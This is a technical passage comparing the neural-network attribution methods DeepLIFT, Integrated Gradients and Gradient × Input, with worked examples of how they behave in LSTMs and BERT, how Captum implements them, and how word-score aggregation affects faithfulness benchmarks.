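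One drawback of RevealCancel is that it may give non-zero scores to the positive and negative parts of noise reaching a unit that does not fire. Rescale gives all of that noise a score of zero. In the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which scan for patterns, and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. This mixture also corrected cases in which Gradient × Input, IG and pure Rescale missed one of two patterns that the network needed together. But on digits, adding Rescale made the results worse. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes the same mixture as the default in version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software.

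RevealCancel's averaging over orders of arrival comes from game theory, where the resulting score is called the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, interpret DeepLIFT as an approximation to Shapley values that assumes independent features and a linear model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased but quick to compute. GradientSHAP, another common comparison method, builds on the idea of averaging IG scores over many reference inputs, which Koenen and Wright (2023) call ExpectedGradient in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*.

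### A gradient with averaged slopes

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes f′(z) at its nonlinearities, where z is the number entering the nonlinearity. DeepLIFT replaces each f′(z) with another quantity and keeps the weights unchanged. In the table, z̄ and x̄ are the values of z and x for the reference input.

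| Method | Slope used at each nonlinearity | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

DeepLIFT replaces the derivative of each activation function f with the average slope of f between z̄ and z. This follows because the Linear multiplier is a weight, the Rescale multiplier is this average slope, and the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives. Programmers can therefore compute DeepLIFT in a standard library by overriding the derivative of each activation function, without changing the layers.

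In a ReLU network with a reference of zeros, this version of DeepLIFT can differ from Gradient × Input only because of units that switch on or off between the reference and the input. A unit that is active in both passes has an average slope of 1, and a unit that is inactive in both has an average slope of 0, so both match the ordinary derivative. If the network also has no biases, every z̄ is zero and the average slope is ReLU(z)/z, which is again the derivative. DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and Gradient × Input then give identical scores, as does IG, by the result that Hesse and colleagues used.

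Koenen and Wright state this equivalence too broadly, for any activation function that passes through the origin and with no condition on biases. Tanh passes through the origin, but its slope at 2 is about 0.07, while its average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.48. A single tanh unit with an input of 2 therefore gets a score of 0.14 from Gradient × Input and 0.96 from DeepLIFT.

### How close DeepLIFT comes to Integrated Gradients

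With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores as IG. As the input moves along IG's straight line, the number entering each hidden unit changes at a constant rate from z̄ to z. The average of f′ along this line is therefore (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄), which is the Rescale slope.

The invented network from the previous section, f = 3h₁ + 2h₂ with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), illustrates the difference. From the baseline to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the input to h₁ rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so Rescale uses an average slope of 2/3 instead of the gradient of 1. The unit h₂ is zero in both passes and contributes nothing. Rescale therefore gives 2 × 3 × 2/3 = 4 to x₁ and 1 × 3 × 2/3 = 2 to x₂.

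| Method, with zero as reference | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Exact Shapley values | 6.5 | −0.5 | 6 |

Rescale corrects the total, since its scores add up to the output of 6. But it only reduces both Gradient × Input scores by a third, so a metric based on the ranking of the features would show no improvement. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 7, and the Rescale and IG scores don't reflect this at all. RevealCancel comes closer because it accounts for the two inputs cancelling at h₂. Its scores still differ from the Shapley values because both inputs increase h₁, and RevealCancel treats influences of the same sign as one group.

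In deeper networks DeepLIFT and IG can part ways. IG averages the product of the slopes along a path, while DeepLIFT multiplies their averages. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both cases. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g. In g, the inner ReLU for x₁ has an average slope of 2/3 between the reference and the input. The outer ReLU's input is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 1 there, and x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. But along the straight line between the two points, the outer ReLU's input first falls below zero, so that ReLU is inactive for half of the line. IG accounts for this, while DeepLIFT uses only the values at the endpoints.

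Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw because training could produce either network, and the explanation should not depend on which. They attribute it to the failure of the chain rule for finite differences. However, their formula describes a single chain of quantities, where the differences would cancel like fractions. The chain rule fails only when a unit combines several inputs, as in g. DeepLIFT scores do depend on how a network implements its function, but this matters little when a benchmark tests explanations of one fixed model.

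### The Sensitivity-n experiment

Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n to find out how the methods behave on trained networks. An attribution method satisfies this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. For n = 1, the scores must equal those of leave-one-out. When n is the total number of features, the property is completeness with a zero reference.

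No method that gives one score per feature can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. In the saturated network, for example, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so n = 1 requires both scores to be zero. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, so n = 2 requires the same two scores to add up to 1.

They therefore measured how closely each method satisfied the property. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the sets' summed scores and the changes in output. The values of n ranged from one to about 80% of the features, and results were averaged over 1,000 inputs per dataset. They compared Gradient × Input, IG, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT with Rescale, and Occlusion-1, which replaces one feature at a time with zero. For digits, they trained two architectures with four activation functions each.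 They also used two larger image classifiers and two sentiment classifiers for IMDB reviews.

DeepLIFT and IG had very similar results on most tasks, especially with simple models, and Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster approximation to IG. Occlusion-1 best predicted the effect of removing a few features, but its correlation fell steadily as more were removed, and the gradient-based methods were better for large sets. On one digit network with tanh units, Gradient × Input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient methods did. On Inception V3, the largest image model, all the gradient methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

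A correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so in the invented network, Gradient × Input's 6 and 3 would do exactly as well as Rescale's 4 and 2. High agreement in this experiment shows that two methods divide credit in similar proportions, but it is little evidence that their totals are right. Random sets also differ from the top-scored words that comprehensiveness removes, so a method that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

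### Where signals multiply

DeepLIFT and IG disagreed on one of the two IMDB classifiers, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful scores on it. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates a memory. It controls the memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the text and multiplies with other signals. Their LSTM had 64 units and reached 87.3% accuracy, the same as their near-linear IMDB network, on which all the methods agreed.

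The Linear and Rescale rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but a gate multiplies two numbers that both change between the reference and the input. Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary derivative to pass scores through such products. They point out that DeepLIFT then loses completeness, using the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) as an example. With a reference of zero for both inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 give factors of 2 and 1, so the output is 2. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so each input receives credit for the full product. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂, which add up to 4, twice the output.

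Other rules for products avoid the double counting. In the 2016 version of the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues derived one that weights each factor's change by the midpoint between the other factor's reference and actual values. The 2017 version omits this rule and lists how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, as an open question. Another option is to treat the gate as a fixed weight and give all the credit to the signal it controls. The table shows the result of each rule for the example, with ReLU(x₁ − 1) as the gate.

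| Treatment of the product | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Midpoint rule from 2016 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gate as a fixed weight | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

Three of the four treatments recover the correct total, but they divide it very differently. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as an axiom of DeepLIFT, but the example shows that it holds only if every operation has a suitable rule. Attention in a transformer also multiplies signals that the network computes, so the same choice of treatment arises there.

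The LSTM result may therefore reflect the treatment of gates more than DeepLIFT itself. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They call Ancona and colleagues' results for recurrent networks inconclusive because the ordinary derivative breaks the conservation of scores that methods such as LRP depend on.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide evidence for this view in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. Their version of DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule and treated gates as fixed weights. They shuffled sentences from different Yelp reviews, joined them in groups of ten and had a classifier label each mixture as positive or negative. An attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a review whose true label matched the prediction.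 With an LSTM, DeepLIFT scored a hit in 94% of cases, compared with 85% for IG and 81% for Gradient × Input, all three applied to the logit. The same test on newsgroup posts gave 78%, 60% and 59%, in the same order.

The Yelp test separates the methods poorly, because positive reviews contain negative sentences and a randomly chosen word scores 70%. On newsgroup posts, random choice scores only 22%, and DeepLIFT's lead is larger. DeepLIFT had no such lead on a convolutional network, which has no gates. The three methods tied at 89% on newsgroup posts with that network. On Yelp reviews, Gradient × Input reached 95% when Poerner and colleagues applied it to the probability, while DeepLIFT reached 87%. They suspect that DeepLIFT did worse on Yelp because they applied it to a single logit of a two-class model, where evidence for one class can also act through the other class's logit.

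## What happens to both methods inside a transformer

Attention multiplies signals that all depend on the text, as an LSTM's gates do. Ancona and colleagues limited their formulas to layers "without multiplicative units", so the equivalences between Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (IG) do not carry over to BERT. Each BERT layer uses attention to exchange information between tokens, then passes every token's vector through a small network with the GELU activation function. Layer normalisation follows the embeddings and each of these two steps.

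### Attention multiplies

The simplest product is f = x₁x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2, so Gradient × Input gives each factor a score of 6. Leave-one-out gives the same scores, since setting either factor to zero makes the output zero. The two methods agree because f is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output. IG averages each derivative along a straight line from zero to the input. Each derivative grows steadily from zero to its final value along that line, so its average is half that value and the scores are 3 and 3.

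Neither answer is better on every erasure test. Suppose we add a third feature, x₃ = 5, so that f = x₁x₂ + x₃ and the output is 11. Gradient × Input ranks x₁ and x₂ first, with 6 each, while IG ranks x₃ first.

| Features removed | Gradient × Input's choice | IG's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One | x₁, output falls by 6 | x₃, output falls by 5 |
| Two | x₁ and x₂, output falls by 6 | x₃ and x₁, output falls by 11 |

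Gradient × Input does better than DeepLIFT when we remove one feature. If we remove a second, however, the feature it ranks next is part of a product that the first removal already set to zero, so removing it has no further effect on that product.

Attention has more factors than this. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores for each query into weights that sum to 1. The output for the querying token is the weighted sum of the values. A token that others attend to therefore enters the calculation twice, through its key and its value.

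A simplified attention layer shows the effect. It has no softmax, and each token's vector is a single number that also serves as its query, key and value. When a token with the number 2 attends to a token with the number 3, it receives 2 (query) × 3 (key) × 3 (value) = 18.

| Method, with zero as reference | Attending token | Attended token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 18 | 36 | 54 |
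| Leave-one-out | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT with the midpoint rule | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 |

The Gradient × Input scores now add up to three times the output, and only the attending token's score matches leave-one-out. The DeepLIFT row assumes that the query and key are multiplied first, as in a real transformer. Multiplying the key and value first would produce the same output, but DeepLIFT would then give 9 to each token.

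The overcounting persists with softmax, but the total is no longer a whole multiple of the output. For example, attention scores of 1.10 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so if the two values are 1 and 0, the output is 0.75. If all the token vectors become 1% longer and there are no biases, the values grow by 1% and the attention scores by about 2%, which shifts weight to the first token. Because of this shift, the Gradient × Input scores add up to 1.16 instead of 0.75.

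### Layer normalisation cancels the sum

Layer normalisation brings each token's vector to a standard scale. For a vector u whose entries have mean μ and variance σ², it computes

LN(u) = γ × (u − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we multiply u by a positive number c, the numerator and the standard deviation both grow by the factor c, so the result hardly changes. Nothing later in the model can then depend on c either. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output f changes with c, at c = 1, is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores over the vector:

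Σₖ uₖ × ∂f/∂uₖ ≈ 0

The sum is not exactly zero because of ε. It equals ε/(σ² + ε) times the same sum for the normalised vector (u − μ)/√(σ² + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻¹², this factor is about one trillionth.

This result holds wherever a vector affects the output only through a layer normalisation, as every vector that BERT normalises does. The individual products can be large even though they cancel when summed, so a word score based on their norm need not be small.

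The sum is a very poor estimate of what happens when we set the vector to zero. As the vector shrinks, the output stays flat until the vector is very close to zero, where ε starts to matter. IG from a zero vector can also fail, because a few dozen points on the line would probably miss the small region where the output changes. A reply in a Captum support thread, copied on the debugging site Lightrun, suggests attributing to the inputs of BERT's LayerNorm. Gradient × Input, summed over the vector, would give every token there a score of about zero.

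Most users multiply the gradient by the word embedding alone, which avoids a score of zero. BERT adds a position vector p and a segment vector s to the word embedding w before it normalises, so u = w + p + s. The segment vector marks which of two input texts a token belongs to. All three have the same gradient g, and since u · g ≈ 0,

w · g ≈ −(p + s) · g

A word's score is therefore the negative of the combined score that its position and segment vectors would get. The gradient has no component along u, so the score depends only on the part of w perpendicular to u.

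A two-dimensional example shows the consequences. To keep the arithmetic short, the normalisation here divides u by its length without subtracting the mean. The output is 10 times the first entry of the normalised vector. If w = (3, 0) and p + s = (0, 4), then u = (3, 4) has length 5 and the output is 6. The gradient with respect to u is (1.28, −0.96), so Gradient × Input gives the word a score of 3.84 and the other two vectors a combined score of −3.84. Removing the word would leave (0, 4) and lower the output by 6. In the next table, the word vector is longer and the rest is unchanged.

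| Length of the word vector | Effect of removing the word | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 7.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

As a word comes to dominate its token's vector, its score falls even though its true effect grows. This is saturation again, caused here by normalisation. How much it distorts word rankings in a trained BERT depends on the vectors' relative lengths, which can't be derived from the algebra.

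A method that satisfies completeness must attribute the full effect to the word in this example, because nothing else differs from the reference. DeepLIFT can do this if we split normalisation into simpler steps. Subtracting the mean is a weighted sum, so the Linear rule covers it. We need the Rescale rule for the inverse of the standard deviation, and a rule for products to multiply that inverse by the centred vector. In the first row, the midpoint rule gives 6.75 for the change in the entry and −0.75 for the change in the divisor, for a total of 6. If the software uses the ordinary gradient for normalisation, DeepLIFT's multipliers cancel over u, as the gradient does.

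### GELU and softmax

GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Its graph looks like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. Because GELU has one input, the Rescale rule applies without changes, and the resulting multiplier can differ from the gradient even in sign. At −1, GELU outputs −0.16 and its slope is −0.08, but with a reference input of 0, Rescale uses the average slope between 0 and −1, which is +0.16.

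Softmax is harder because every weight depends on every score. A shortcut that divides each weight's change by the change in its own score ignores this dependence. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 0 on the reference, and 1.10 and 0.001 on the input. The second token's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the first score rose, but the shortcut attributes the fall to the second score and gives it a multiplier of −0.25/0.001 = −250.

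A multiplier of −250 does not break completeness by itself, since −250 × 0.001 is −0.25, the correct change. But the multiplier then passes back through the product of query and key. If the software uses the ordinary derivative there, the contributions no longer add up to the score's change of 0.001, and the multiplier makes the mismatch 250 times larger.

### What Captum computes

Captum, Meta's interpretability library for PyTorch, implements DeepLIFT under the name DeepLift. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation recommends it for large datasets, on the grounds that it runs much faster than IG and its quality is comparable. The example on PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page is consistent with the claim about quality, since DeepLift and IG give identical scores to four decimal places on a toy ReLU network with one hidden layer. As the previous section showed, the same would happen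 on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, but that result does not extend to BERT.

Captum implements only the Rescale rule, and for years it relied on module hooks. A PyTorch model consists of modules, named components that the programmer registers when building the model. A hook is code that runs when a module does, and Captum used hooks to replace the derivative of each activation with a finite difference. But programmers can also call softmax or GELU as a plain function inside the forward pass. Then there is no module to hook, and PyTorch uses the ordinary derivative without an error message. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the genomics toolkit tangermeme, warns that hooks can miss even built-in layers in this way and make the attributions incorrect.

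This gap affected Hugging Face's transformers. The PyTorch forum thread *Accessing input/output of unnamed functional layers via hooks* points out that the code for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, calls softmax as a function. A Captum user found that BERT's softmax and hidden activations were not registered as modules either. Layer normalisation is a module, but Captum has no rule for it, and the products in attention are not modules.

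It follows that on an unmodified Hugging Face BERT, older versions of Captum used the ordinary gradient for nearly the whole backward pass. The main exception would be the tanh just before the output layer. This is an inference from the code, but a fairly safe one. The resulting score for a word with embedding w and reference embedding w′ is close to

(w − w′) · g

This is almost exactly Gradient × Input when the reference is all zeros. If the reference is the padding token instead, the two differ mainly by w′ · g, the dot product of the padding vector and the gradient.

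### A completeness error of twelve million

Captum's convergence delta measures how far the scores miss the total they should add up to. In 2020 the user lannelin tried to fix DeepLift on BERT by registering softmax as a module, and the delta on the same inputs went from −1.93 to −12,386,754 (*Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, Lightrun's copy of the discussion). Even −1.93 would be a large error if the output was a probability, which cannot change by more than 1. The user found the scores misleading compared with IG's both before and after the change.

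The entry-by-entry softmax rule is a likely cause, together with a normalisation step in Captum's code at the time, which subtracted the average multiplier from each multiplier. With the second token's weight as the output in the example above, the multipliers are 0 and −250. Subtracting their average of −125 gives 125 and −125. Multiplied by the score changes of 1.10 and 0.001, these add up to about 137, but the true change is −0.25. Such errors can compound over twelve layers of attention.

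The discussion supports this explanation. Captum developer NarineK reproduced the problem on a model with two ReLUs and a softmax, and found that the totals matched only when softmax used the same rule as the other nonlinearities. In the June 2026 code, the two rules are identical. With a changed normalisation, lannelin got a delta of −8.5 and a ranking similar to IG's. However, the −8.5 seems to come from a model with one hidden layer, while the 1,294,020 earlier in the same comment came from one with twelve. The error grew again with three hidden layers, so lannelin suspected that each layer magnifies it.

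### The newer code

Captum used to depend on hooks alone, but its June 2026 code also intercepts common functions during the forward pass, including GELU, softmax, multiplication, division and matrix products. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a reference of zeros, its product rule attributes 3 to each input, the same as IG. Matrix products follow the midpoint rule.

The change probably dates from after March 2025. piwheels' *captum* page lists version 0.8.0 on 27 March 2025 and version 0.9.0 on 17 April 2026. The release notes for versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.0, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, don't mention support for functional operations in DeepLift. The 0.6.0 notes mention a new way of attaching hooks, but only to support modules that overwrite their inputs. The June code may be newer than 0.9.0, so users can't tell from the version number alone which rules they have, but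 they can check by searching the installed file for "_DeepLiftTensorOpMode". Captum's *FAQ* still warns that DeepLift will not work properly with functional nonlinearities.

Even the newer code does not cover all of BERT. Its list includes squares, inverse square roots and products, so it can handle a normalisation written out step by step. The list does not include PyTorch's built-in layer_norm function or scaled_dot_product_attention, which performs the whole attention calculation in one call. Both therefore appear to keep the ordinary gradient, and a model that uses them would still have the cancellation described above.

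The new softmax rule also has a problem. To avoid overflow, the code subtracts the largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. It then applies the Rescale rule to this subtraction one entry at a time. In the two-token example, the first score is the largest on the input and ties for largest on the reference, so after the subtraction it is 0 on both. The second score goes from 0 on the reference to about −1.10 on the input. The table shows how the 0.25 rise in the first token's weight is divided between the two scores.

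| Rule | First score (up 1.10) | Second score (up 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Captum, softmax as a module | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Captum, softmax as a function | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The functional rule gives all the credit to the score that barely moved. If that score had not moved at all, both scores would get zero and the total would be wrong. More generally, a token whose score is the largest in both passes gets no credit through its score. The total can be correct even when the credit is divided unreasonably, so a small convergence delta is not enough to show that the attributions are sound. Redesigned backward rules such as AttnLRP handle softmax and products differently.

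### Reading published DeepLIFT scores

Other software uses the same name for different calculations. PyHealth, a library for models of health records, has a DeepLift that applies the Rescale rule only to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh modules and uses the ordinary gradient for everything else. It then multiplies all the scores by one factor so that they sum to the change in the output. This forces the scores to satisfy completeness, so completeness no longer works as a check on them. The factor can also be negative. If the raw scores are 6 and 3 and the output fell by 3, the factor is −1/3 and the scores become −2 and −1, which reverses their ranking.

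A published score for "DeepLIFT on BERT" may therefore come from a method quite different from the 2017 algorithm. If the researchers ran an older version of Captum on an unmodified Hugging Face model, they compared Gradient × Input with a near copy of itself that used a different reference. A gap between the two methods, such as the one in Sanyal and Ren's results, would then mostly reflect the choice of reference and be weak evidence for or against finite differences. Whether this applies to a given paper depends on its software version, any changes to the model, and the reference input. If DeepLIFT used a reference of zeros and its scores match Gradient × Input's almost exactly, the finite differences were probably never applied.

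## Turning embedding gradients into word scores

A backward pass through BERT produces 768 numbers for each token, but an erasure metric needs a ranked list of words. The name "Gradient × Input" doesn't specify how to convert one into the other, so researchers must decide which output to differentiate, how to reduce 768 numbers to one, how to combine the pieces of a split word, and whether a strongly negative score counts as important.

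### Logit, probability or loss

For a classifier with one output, Gradient × Input ranks the words the same way on the logit and on the probability, because the two gradients differ only by the factor p(1 − p), which is the same for every word. Integrated Gradients (IG) may rank them differently, because it averages gradients at many points and p(1 − p) changes from point to point. The factor is largest at p = 0.5, so IG on the probability gives more weight to points where p is near 0.5 than IG on the logit does.

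Some studies differentiate the training loss. For a label with probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, and its derivative is −1/p times the derivative of p. If the model predicted that label, every score is multiplied by this same negative factor. Taking a norm then leaves the word ranking unchanged, but taking a sum reverses it unless the researcher flips the sign. If the model misclassified the text, the scores explain a label that it did not choose.

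A generative language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so a gradient method needs a target score to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a log-probability as an example. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) instead subtracts the score of an alternative label from the score of the predicted one. With Gradient × Input, this difference gives the same result for logits and log-probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels.

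The gradient functions in ferret, a Python toolkit for explaining text models, differentiate the logit of class 1 unless the user names another class. If class 1 means "positive" and the model calls a review negative, the default puts the words that count against the prediction at the top of its ranking. Erasing those words would probably give a negative comprehensiveness score.

### What a norm discards

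Suppose embeddings had two dimensions instead of 768, and multiplying gradient by input gave these products for two words. The L1 norm adds the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.

| Word | Products | Sum | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| dull | 3 and −4 | −1 | −0.5 | 7 | 5 |

The sum ranks "charming" first and the L2 norm ranks "dull" first. The mean always gives the same ranking as the sum, since every embedding has the same number of dimensions.

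A norm discards the direction of a word's effect. A third word with products of 3 and 4 would have the same L2 norm as "dull", 5, even though its products sum to 7 and those of "dull" sum to −1. This seems to matter in an example from Poerner and colleagues. An LSTM predicted a plural verb after "few if any events in history", and IG with an L2 norm gave its highest score to "history", the only singular noun.

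Unlike the sum, the L2 norm of the products does not estimate the effect of removing a word, and it depends on the choice of axes. For example, if the embedding and gradient are both (1, 1), the products have a sum of 2 and an L2 norm of 1.41. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 0), which leaves the sum at 2 but raises the norm to 2, even though a network with rotated embeddings and a matching first layer would make exactly the same predictions. The L2 norm of the plain gradient doesn't change under rotation. It measures sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a little.

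Signed aggregation also causes problems on BERT. As the previous section showed, layer normalisation ties a word's summed Gradient × Input score to the scores of its position and segment vectors. The signed mean of the plain gradient is even less useful. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to all 768 entries of a word embedding does not change the output. The derivative for such a shift is the sum of the gradient's entries, so both the sum and the mean must be zero, and any differences between words' signed means are rounding error.

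### Pieces, markers and repeated words

When a tokenizer splits a rare word, we have to combine the scores of its pieces. Adding works for signed Gradient × Input scores, because the sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing all the pieces' embeddings together. Adding norms, however, favours words with many pieces. If a word has three pieces with norms of 0.4 each, adding gives it 1.2, which ranks it above an unsplit word with a norm of 0.9, while averaging gives it 0.4, which ranks it below. The same choice applies to longer spans. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences, so a sentence doesn't score higher just for being long, but a single decisive word counts for less in a long sentence.

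For IG, ferret keeps the markers at the start and end of the text in the reference input, so they don't change along the path and their scores are zero. Its Gradient × Input has no explicit reference and can give the markers any score. Unless the experimenter drops them, they can be among the top-scored tokens for Gradient × Input but not for IG.

In ferret, comparing the plain gradient with Gradient × Input changes the aggregation as well as the method. The library sums over the embedding dimensions for both, but it gets the plain gradient from Captum's Saliency function, which returns absolute values by default. The "Gradient" scores are therefore L1 norms, while the "Gradient (x Input)" scores are signed sums.

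Signs also matter when averaging a word's scores over many texts. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on dementia detection, computes both the signed and absolute mean scores for each word. A word that scores 2 in one text and −2 in another has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 2.

### Mean against L2 norm on three architectures

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the mean with the L2 norm on a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, training five models of each kind per dataset. The datasets were e-SNLI, tweets labelled by sentiment, and long film reviews. (The paper's tables call the reviews "IMDB", but they are a different and much smaller collection, with 199 test reviews.)

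To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest scores first, and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A smaller area is better because it means performance fell sooner. The table shows the results for Gradient × Input.

| Model | Aggregation | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
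| BERT | L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| CNN | Mean | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| CNN | L2 norm | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 |
| LSTM | Mean | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| LSTM | L2 norm | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |

Random word scores got 56.1, 49.3 and 56.5. On BERT, Gradient × Input with the mean was about as good as random on two datasets and worse on the third. With the L2 norm, it had the best result of all nine methods on e-SNLI and tweets, ahead of LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values.

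The film review results are harder to interpret. With BERT, the four methods with unsigned scores were level with random, and the five with signed scores were all at least 9 points worse. Leave-one-out was the worst, at 69.0, even though it directly measures the effect of removing words. This may be due more to how the test handled signs than to the quality of the methods. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 9 points for the L2 variants.

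Results from Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because positive and negative entries cancel. Their own explanation is that averaging so many values smooths out the differences, but dividing every sum by 768 can't change a ranking. One of their methods, guided backpropagation, is the plain gradient with negative values blocked at every ReLU. BERT uses GELU, so there should be nothing to block, and with the L2 norm both methods score 38.01 on e-SNLI. With the mean, guided backpropagation scores 53.4 and the plain gradient 38.0, probably because the code for the plain gradient took absolute values before averaging, so nothing could cancel.

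They also tried to predict the model's confidence from the gap between a text's scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes. Discarding the sign, as the L2 norm does, increased the error for the CNN. On film reviews, the average error was 0.071 with the mean of Gradient × Input and 0.130 with its L2 norm. On e-SNLI, it was 0.110 with the mean and 0.140 with the L2 norm. For BERT, the two were nearly equal.

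### Do translations get the same scores?

Erasing words leaves unnatural text, so Zaman and Belinkov (2022) devised a test without erasure in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They started from Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs, and used translations as the similar inputs.

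They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to label English sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They then scored the words of each English text and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. An alignment tool matched the translated words to the English ones, so "8pm" received the sum of the German scores for "20" and "Uhr". They averaged the rank correlations between the English scores and the matched scores. On the English texts, they also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over removals of 1% to 50% of the tokens.

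| Method (target: top prediction) | Cross-lingual correlation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, mean | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| IG, mean | 0.19 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| IG, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
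| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |

Gradient × Input with the L2 norm had the highest correlation of all the methods, and Zaman and Belinkov recommend it for the most faithful explanations. The activation row gives reason to doubt this. The activation score is the length of a layer's activation vector, computed without any gradient, so it takes no account of which label the model chose, yet its correlation was still 0.70. Consistency across translations is at best a necessary condition for faithfulness, because scores can agree across languages when translated words have vectors of similar length, whether or not those words mattered to the prediction. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so it may owe part of its lead over the plain gradient to the same effect.

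The L2 norm does only slightly better than the mean on the erasure tests, and not under every target. When Zaman and Belinkov differentiated the loss, Gradient × Input had a higher comprehensiveness with the mean (0.307) than with the norm (0.298). The cross-lingual correlations barely changed, at 0.08 with the mean and 0.72 with the norm.

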